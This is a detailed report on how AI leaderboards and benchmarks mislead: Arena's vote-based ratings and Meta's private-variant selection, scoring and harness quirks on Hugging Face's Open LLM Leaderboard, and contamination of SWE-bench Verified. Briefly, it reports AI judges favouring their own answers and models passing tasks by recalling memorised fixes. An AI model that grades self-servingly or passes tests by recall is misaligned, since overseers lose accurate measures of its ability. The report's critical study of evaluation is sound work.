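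Arena still publishes its text leaderboard both with and without style control, and the choice can change who comes first. Two prediction markets let people bet on which company would have the best AI model on Arena at the end of July 2026. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of July* used the ranking with style control off, while its *Will Amazon have the 1 AI model at the end of July* used the ranking with it on.

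### The American lead, in votes

The rating formula turns the Index's 39 points into something easier to judge:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

If the best American and best Chinese models answered the same prompts, the American one would get about 56% of the votes, excluding ties. Stanford HAI took its figures from the leaderboard with style control on, so the 56% applies to answers of similar length and formatting. The other Arena score gaps it reports convert to vote shares in the same way.

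| Gap reported in the Index | Points | Index's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Closed over open-weight models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

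The Index's percentages have no clear meaning. Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives 2.7%, but that figure makes sense only if a rating of zero means no ability, the way zero kilograms means no weight. The votes determine only the differences between ratings, and Arena adds an arbitrary constant to put the numbers in the familiar range of chess ratings. If the constant were 1,000 points lower, the two models would be rated 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If it were 1,000 points higher, the lead would be 1.6%. The American model would get 56% of the votes in either case.

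Even with Arena's constant, the percentage lead depends on which model's score is the denominator. Stanford HAI gives the lead of closed over open-weight models in March 2026 as 3.4% in the body of the chapter and 3.3% in its highlights. It probably divided the 49-point gap by the open model's score (1,454) in the body and by the closed model's score (1,503) in the highlights.

Percentages of this kind also make large gaps look small. The highlights describe the American lead over the past year as "remaining in the single digits". For the gap to reach 10% at Arena's current level, the best Chinese model would have to trail by about 146 points and lose 70% of the votes. Winning 56% of the votes is a modest lead, and someone who tried both models on a few questions probably wouldn't notice it. But the lead is eight times the 5 points of February 2025, an increase the Index shows as a move from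 0.4% to 2.7%. It also reflects only people's preferences. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the gap separately by merging benchmark results.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and its model Maverick went straight to second place on Arena. Users who tried it did not find it that good, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released to the public.

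Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test data and attributed the model's uneven quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their set-ups. Still, nobody disputes that the tested and released models differed, so Maverick's second place was little evidence of how good the released model was.

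Three weeks later Singh and colleagues published their study. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. They combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models under test, they also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves.

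Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private models, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants, look at the scores and publish only the best. The counts rely on the models' responses about their own identity, so some attributions may be wrong, and they cover the months when Meta was preparing a big release.

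Picking the best score inflates it because every score contains some luck. Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants. On average, the highest of their measured scores will be

expected best score = true score + c(N) × standard error

where c(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A standard error of 10 points takes about 1,200 votes per variant. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants shows about 20 points too much. Those 20 points correspond to winning only 53% of votes against an identical model, which no user would notice. In a ranking they are worth a lot, since in March 2026 only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth.

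Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain can be genuine. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will look about 28 points better than the average variant, with half of that gap due to real improvement and half to luck. Nobody outside Arena and Meta can make this calculation for Llama 4, because the scores of its private variants are not public.

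Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the scores of the identical pair lie within each other's margins of error. That is correct, and a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores benefits from that chance variation.

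Arena's objection to the team's simulation is stronger. It pointed out that the spread of scores was an arbitrary choice. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, the measured scores would need to vary by about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second, far more than vote counts in the thousands can explain. A spread that large would have to come mostly from real differences between variants, so the best one really would be better.

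Arena estimates the bias at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 14 points for the same case, so the two sides agree on the mechanism and differ mainly on the size of the effect. Arena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in after release. If a model enters with 1,200 votes and a score that is 20 points too high by luck, and then collects 2,000 new votes, its pooled score is still about 7.5 points too high.

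### Who gets the votes

Each battle also produces data that developers can use to train their models. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. Under the rules at the time, developers whose models ran on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

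Much of the difference came from how often each model appeared. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but publicly listed only 47 as retired. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. LMArena says the study put it at 8.8% and gives the true figure as 40.9%. But the study's figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models, whose training data and code are public as well as their weights. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

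To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training material taken from Arena: none, 30% or 70%. Another AI model then compared their answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The study's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from the first rate to the last.

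On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data had made their answers to Arena-style prompts more appealing without improving their knowledge. LMArena rightly notes that no humans voted in this experiment, so the 112% can't be read as a gain on the live leaderboard. The comparison also started from a weak model, which had more room to improve than a leading one would.

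Arena data might also help a developer because visitors often repeat their own prompts and one another's. In 197,217 short conversations that reached Cohere's models, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. A live leaderboard is harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark, but a company that sees a fifth of the traffic can still learn a good deal about the prompts its models will face the next month.

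### What Arena changed

In its first public response, reported by The Decoder, Arena defended private testing as a way to find the variant people like best. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and promised clearer rules. The table compares the study's five recommendations with the rules of 30 April 2026.

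| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | No. Scores of unreleased models go privately to the developer, who may also withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No. Developers may test as many as Arena's system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena may retire models that are outdated or that cheaper models beat |
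| Choose pairings so as to reduce uncertainty | In part. Public models usually appear equally often, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Yes |

Arena also fixed the problem that Llama 4 had exposed. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 it began marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This reduces the advantage from lucky variants but doesn't eliminate it, because a developer can still choose the winner in private and have a high score at launch, when the press is paying attention.

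Arena still treats models differently in other ways. A developer may choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its answers, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard ran every model under the same harness. Arena also shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena began as an academic project and now has investors to satisfy. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The venture firm Felicis and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the next round, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. *AI Evaluation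 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists other backers including Andreessen Horowitz, Dell Technologies Capital and Salesforce Ventures, whose parent company builds AI models itself.

Arena's revenue raises a more direct conflict of interest, because some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed analyses of models' performance to AI laboratories and other companies (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in January.

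No one has shown that paying customers get better ratings. Arena has published its ranking software and releases some of its votes, so outsiders can repeat much of the calculation. But they can't check the private tests, where Singh and colleagues found the largest differences between developers.

### Preference and correctness

Each vote records which answer a person preferred for a prompt they chose. Arena's visitors are not a representative sample of the public, and Singh and colleagues say software developers are overrepresented. In a set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Most questions are also fairly easy. Arena classified only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level in November 2025.

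Factors unrelated to the answers also affect votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats on its site into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both effects with the method it uses for style.

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, which makes this problem harder to fix. In July 2026 Arena published an attempt to measure correctness. The team sampled about 130,000 text battles, split the answers into single claims that a web search could settle, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the factual comparison. About 87% of the claims in text chat were true, and a typical answer contained five claims. If errors were spread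 evenly, about half of such answers would contain at least one false claim.

The factual ranking and the voters' ranking had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called them "largely orthogonal". OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models held their place or rose when factual accuracy counted for more. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held their place or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Arena suggests the rankings differ partly because a long answer full of facts looks thorough and wins votes, but each extra fact is another chance to be wrong.

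Arena now offers a combined ranking in which factual accuracy counts for 25% by default. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, and the standard one still leaves factual accuracy out. The factual check covers only claims that can be looked up, so it misses flawed arguments and bad advice. It also relies on AI models as judges, which Arena calibrated against claims it had already verified. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges comparing answers choose their own 70% more often than people choose them, which is a reason for caution about such judges in general.

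## The Open LLM Leaderboard: testing every model in the same way

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, unlike Arena, scored models on fixed benchmarks and used the same evaluation harness for all of them. It ran from 2023 to March 2025, and Hugging Face says it tested more than 11,000 models in that time.

The project began as an internal tool. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a team at the company had tried to reproduce the results of several published models and found it nearly impossible. Developers gave scores without the code used to produce them, often with prompts tuned to favour their own model. Similarly, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists the MMLU score of Google's Gemini Ultra among those obtained with non-standard prompting.

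Hugging Face made scores comparable by running every model through the same fixed version of one free program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Outsiders could download the program and check any score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that anyone could submit a model and that results became public and permanent. If Meta had submitted its 27 Llama 4 variants here instead of testing them privately on Arena, all 27 scores would have been visible. But a developer could also run the harness privately as often as it liked and submit only the best variant.

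### One benchmark, three scores

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the gap came from the scoring code. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and three widely used programs turned those probabilities into an MMLU answer in different ways.

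The benchmark's original code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", it still gets the point as long as the correct letter beats the other three. HELM takes whatever the model would actually write, so "Zygote" earns nothing. EleutherAI's program, in the version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together:

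score(answer) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, and each p is the probability of that token given the question and the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators can divide it by n to avoid penalising long answers. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
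|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 7 or 8 points on two versions of the MMLU test and loses by 4 on the third. Falcon-7B scores no better than random guessing when it has to pick a letter, but well above chance when the program compares full answers. The model may identify some correct answers but fail to match them to letters. EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face had to run all its models again.

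### The second version

By June 2024 the leaderboard's benchmarks no longer separated the strongest models. Some had reached the human baseline on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short texts. Developers had also trained models on material that included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The harness also wrongly ended a model's GSM8K answer at the first colon, which penalised wordy models.

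Hugging Face replaced the whole set. Version 2 used MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the hardest problems from the MATH competition collection, puzzles of about 1,000 words (MuSR), tests of following formatting instructions (IFEval) and 23 difficult tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). It also changed the average. Each score now ran from random guessing at 0 to a perfect result at 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

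Suppose model A scores 0% on a test with free answers and 52% on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10% and 40%. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. After normalisation, A's 52% becomes 4, and B's 40% becomes roughly zero because it is below chance. The averages are now about 5 for B and 2 for A, which makes more sense because A solved none of the free-answer questions and did little better than chance on the other test.

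The new scale made it harder to compare the leaderboard's scores with developers' own figures. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, a user named diegottt compared a GPQA score of 45.5 from a developer's announcement with the leaderboard's 9.62. If the leaderboard's score is normalised, it corresponds to a raw score of about 32%, so the gap was roughly 13 points rather than 36.

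### Correct answers marked wrong

The same user listed MATH scores of 80 in the announcement and 0 on the leaderboard. Normalisation cannot explain that gap, because MATH answers are not multiple choice and so have no chance score to subtract. A more likely cause is answer extraction, in which a program finds the final answer in a model's text. Models had to end with "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." A model that wrote "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box, got no credit even if 5 was right. The checker also rejected 0.333333 when the answer key had 1/3.

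Users had complained before. When SandInTheDunes asked about low mathematics scores in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the maintainers replied that such models did not follow the format shown in the examples. That is a real failing, but IFEval already tested whether models could follow a format, and the MATH score was supposed to measure mathematics.

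In February 2025 the team switched to a more flexible checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models were credited with an average of 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models and nearly tripled for DeepSeek's. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. For eight months the old checker had run the same code on every model, but it had favoured models that happened to write their answers in a format it could read.

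### Thirty separators

Many benchmark prompts include a few solved examples before the real question, usually five for MMLU, with a separator between them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and other punctuation marks, while keeping everything else fixed. It used the same harness code as the leaderboard.

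| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator. The larger Llama was about as sensitive to this choice as the smaller one, so increasing the model's size had not solved the problem.

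An ordinary evaluator would usually see smaller differences than these extremes suggest. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, and its score with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below that average, which accounts for more than half of the variance across all 30 characters. The spreads were also much smaller on ARC, from 1.8 points for Qwen to 10.5 for Gemma. Still, a new line and an exclamation mark are both unremarkable choices, and the best separator differed from model to model.

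An unsuitable separator seems to lower scores partly by stopping the model from finding the relevant part of the examples. On the simple task of looking up a word in a list, Llama-3.1-8B scored anywhere from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Its internal attention to the right entry was 25% higher with a new line than with a space. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average MMLU score by 14.2 points but the smaller Llama's by only 2.9. Training a model on randomly varied separators did not help.

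### Twenty-six harnesses and four winners

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reported that small changes to multiple-choice tests reorder leaderboards. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much a ranking changes when an evaluator makes only choices that others would accept. It tested twelve open-weight models on the same 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, all benchmarks from the leaderboard's first version.

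Parupudi tested each model with 26 harnesses. Twenty-four of them combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, such as labelling the options with letters or digits. In these, the model wrote its answer. In the other two, the model's answer was the option with the highest probability per token, as in the formula above with division by n. Parupudi used the most ordinary combination (letters, original order, written answer) as the reference.

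Google's gemma4-31b led the reference ranking with 88.0%, but its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across the 26 harnesses. It came first in 16 of them and qwen3-14b in 8. llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b came first in one each, by one question and three questions respectively, margins too small to mean much. With a plain prompt, Gemma won when the options were labelled with letters and Qwen won when they were labelled with digits, in all six orders.

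To compare whole rankings, Parupudi used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It translates directly into pairs of models that change places:

share of pairs reversed = (1 − τ) ÷ 2

The average τ between the reference and the other harnesses was 0.42, so on average about 19 of the 66 possible pairs (29%) swapped order. Larger leads are somewhat less likely to reverse. Mixtral's 8.2-point lead over the smallest model held in every harness, but gemma4-31b's 4.8-point lead over llama3.3-70b reversed in 8 of them.

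Changing the scoring method had the largest effect. On average, only 31% of all questions stayed correct when only the scoring method changed, compared with 40% for the prompt format and 60% for the order of the options. Parupudi's data do not distinguish a wrong answer from one that the program could not read, so part of the effect may be the extraction problem that Hugging Face found in MATH. Excluding the two harnesses that use probability scoring, which some readers may consider unfair to chat models, shrinks the effect, but letters and digits still give different results.

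Parupudi's most striking claim is that neighbouring models were practically tied on the questions both answered "stably", and that the unstable questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap. This claim is weaker than it looks, because a question counts as stable only if a model gets it right under all 26 harnesses or wrong under all 26. Only 2% to 9% of the questions met that test for both models in a pair. These are probably the easiest and hardest questions, on which two models would agree even if one were better. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and no leading proprietary models.

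### What the scores have in common

Because the leaderboard published its detailed results, other researchers could study what the tests measure. Hugging Face had found that scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH were correlated, and that models trained for chat did better on IFEval. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BBH, one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and identifying shapes from drawing code.

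The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities behind many test scores:

B = L·F + E

B contains the scores, F contains each model's hidden abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each task, and E contains the errors specific to individual tasks. Kearns used this method and found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. Ilić and Gignac had called such a factor "artificial general ability" in an earlier analysis of leaderboard data. Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size, since a model's number of parameters explains about 47% of the variation in it.

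Kearns therefore made the abilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count, and transformed the scores to account for guessing and for gains flattening near the top. The analysis then produced three factors instead of one, and these explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps.

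Model size is probably not the whole explanation. When Kearns transformed the scores without adjusting for size, the three factors appeared with almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so they came mostly from the transformation. Removing the effect of size from the raw scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size class, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others, for reasons that parameter count does not capture.

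To test prediction, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the link between abilities and scores using the weaker 80% of models on the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, measured on the transformed scale rather than in percentage points, was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. Results on other tests clearly carry information that size does not. The advantage over the existing method is much less certain, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and 70% of it came from a single scheduling task. Without that task, the errors are 0.89 for Kearns's method and 0.99 for the existing one.

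All 19 tasks also come from the same benchmark and use the same multiple-choice format and harness. The harness took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, so the estimates may partly reflect how well a model handles that procedure. Kearns did not test whether the estimates predict anything outside BBH.

### Eight researchers and their rankings

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied how researchers use leaderboards by interviewing eight computer scientists (five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers). Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks. They still used rankings as a rough filter, and one described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

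All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes, such as Arena, to those based on fixed tests, such as Hugging Face's, partly because a score on MMLU meant little to people outside language research. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use. The three researchers in language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with top-ranked models, but those in human-computer interaction, security and systems felt no such pressure.

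Sadeghi and colleagues say that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Their chart of interview themes, however, marks this sceptical use for only six people, and the use of rankings as a filter for three. Five of the eight had little or no idea that leaderboards existed before the study, and the researchers showed participants examples during the interview, so some may have formed their opinions then.

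The interviews show that a researcher can distrust a ranking and still find it useful, but not how common that is. Even if the eight participants had been a random sample, five out of eight would be compatible with anything from about 24% to 91% of researchers. The sample was not random, because the study recruited through one university department and participants' contacts. Some participants already knew the interviewer, and one person coded all the interviews.

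### The price of equal treatment

Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity on its research computers. Users submitted many variants at once, so version 2 let the community vote on which models to test first. Maintenance was the larger burden. Freezing the harness keeps old and new scores comparable, but it also preserves bugs, and the results increasingly differ from those others get with newer versions. Fixing a bug means retesting thousands of models, as Hugging Face did for MMLU in 2023 and for MATH in 2025.

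The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, a month after the MATH correction. According to Kearns, its creators said it had become obsolete. Models had improved at long reasoning and at acting as agents, and the six benchmarks tested neither. New benchmarks would have required another round of checking and another full run, on tests that take more computing per question.

The next day burtenshaw announced the retirement on Hugging Face's site, listed several community leaderboards and welcomed the end of reliance on a single company. One user replied that independent developers had lost the one place where they could compare their own models with everyone else's. Dominguez reports in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* that Hugging Face later introduced Community Evals, which collects results from the pages where models are published.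 This takes far less computing than running every test, but readers must again find out who produced each score and with which harness.

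## SWE-bench Verified: the life of one widely cited benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the AI Index's "near 100%" headline, appeared in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. Two years later, the best models solved about 97% of its tasks, and OpenAI, which had helped create it, no longer reported scores on it.

### A repository, an issue and hidden tests

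Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, many of them on GitHub. Users report faults in the code as "issues". A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this record of past repairs into a test for AI.

The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code is then run against two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and pass with the human developer's fix, so they check whether the fault is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after that fix, so they check whether the model's change has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every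 test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

One task from SymPy, a mathematics library for Python, is to fix a function that crashes on the expression "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls the function with that expression and checks the result, so any correct repair passes.

To find such tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average repository had 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed about 33 lines.

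Claude 2 had the best result in the original paper, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. It had no tools and wrote each fix after reading files that a keyword search had picked. When it received exactly the files the human developer had edited, it solved 4.8%.

### Why OpenAI checked 1,699 tasks by hand

OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but found tasks that were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion not shown to the model.

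OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one reviewer. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Some tasks had both problems and some had other faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour to complete.

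The same GPT-4o model solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set with the best open-source harness. OpenAI checked whether the new set was simply easier and found that scores had also risen within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been removed.

The remaining tasks are still mostly small jobs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that the reviewers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take 15 minutes to an hour. The reviewers expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates may be low, since when METR timed engineers on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date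 from 2020 or earlier.

### From 2% to 97%, with many harnesses

The last score in the table below comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which the company has since archived. The others come from developers' reports or research papers.

| Date | Model | Score | Harness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% (original set) | Keyword search for files, no tools | Jimenez and colleagues |
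| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Agentless, an open-source program | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | A command line and a file editor | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.2% | A custom harness | Brand and Denain |
| Early 2026 | Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | The coding agent TRAE | *SWE-ABS* |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic's own set-up, average of five runs | Anthropic |
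| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic's own set-up, average of five runs | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program | Vals AI |

Programming harnesses differ in how they let a model open files, edit them and run commands. Some also produce several attempts and choose between them, which costs more and differs from what users of ordinary coding assistants get. The next table compares each model's scores under different harnesses. The GPT-4 scores are from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, and the others are from SWE-bench Verified.

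| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% (early retrieval program) | 28.3% (CodeR) | 25.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard set-up) | 70.2% (custom harness) | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, developer's figure) | 24.6 points |

GPT-4 solved ten times as many tasks under the better harness. DeepSeek's model lost more than 40% of its score when Epoch AI ran it. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. These failures may explain much of the gap.

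Epoch AI had the same problem with its own series when a major upgrade of the harness in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Its default chart now leaves out older results, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Anyone combining the older and newer results would see a jump that no new model had caused. The benchmark's official site mixes simple agents with elaborate systems on its main list, but it also publishes a "bash only" list, on which every model works through the same minimal command-line loop. On the main list, 18 entries (13%) do not name the model they used, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

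### Solutions in the training data

In the six months to February 2026, the best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

The projects are public, so their fixes and release notes are likely to be in the text developers use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django.

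OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini returned the corrected rule for valid usernames. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, a second model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed them. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recite, so this study can't be used to calculate how much contamination added to a score.

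Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, 13.1 points above Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic addressed possible memorization in its system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. An AI auditor compared every submitted fix with the human-written fix and estimated the probability that the model had copied it from memory. A separate check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and rescored the models. With a strict filter, which dropped 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench versions, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

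This makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it is weaker evidence against partial recall. A model that has memorized only the name "edit_only" could write the rest of the fix itself, and the auditor might judge the result original.

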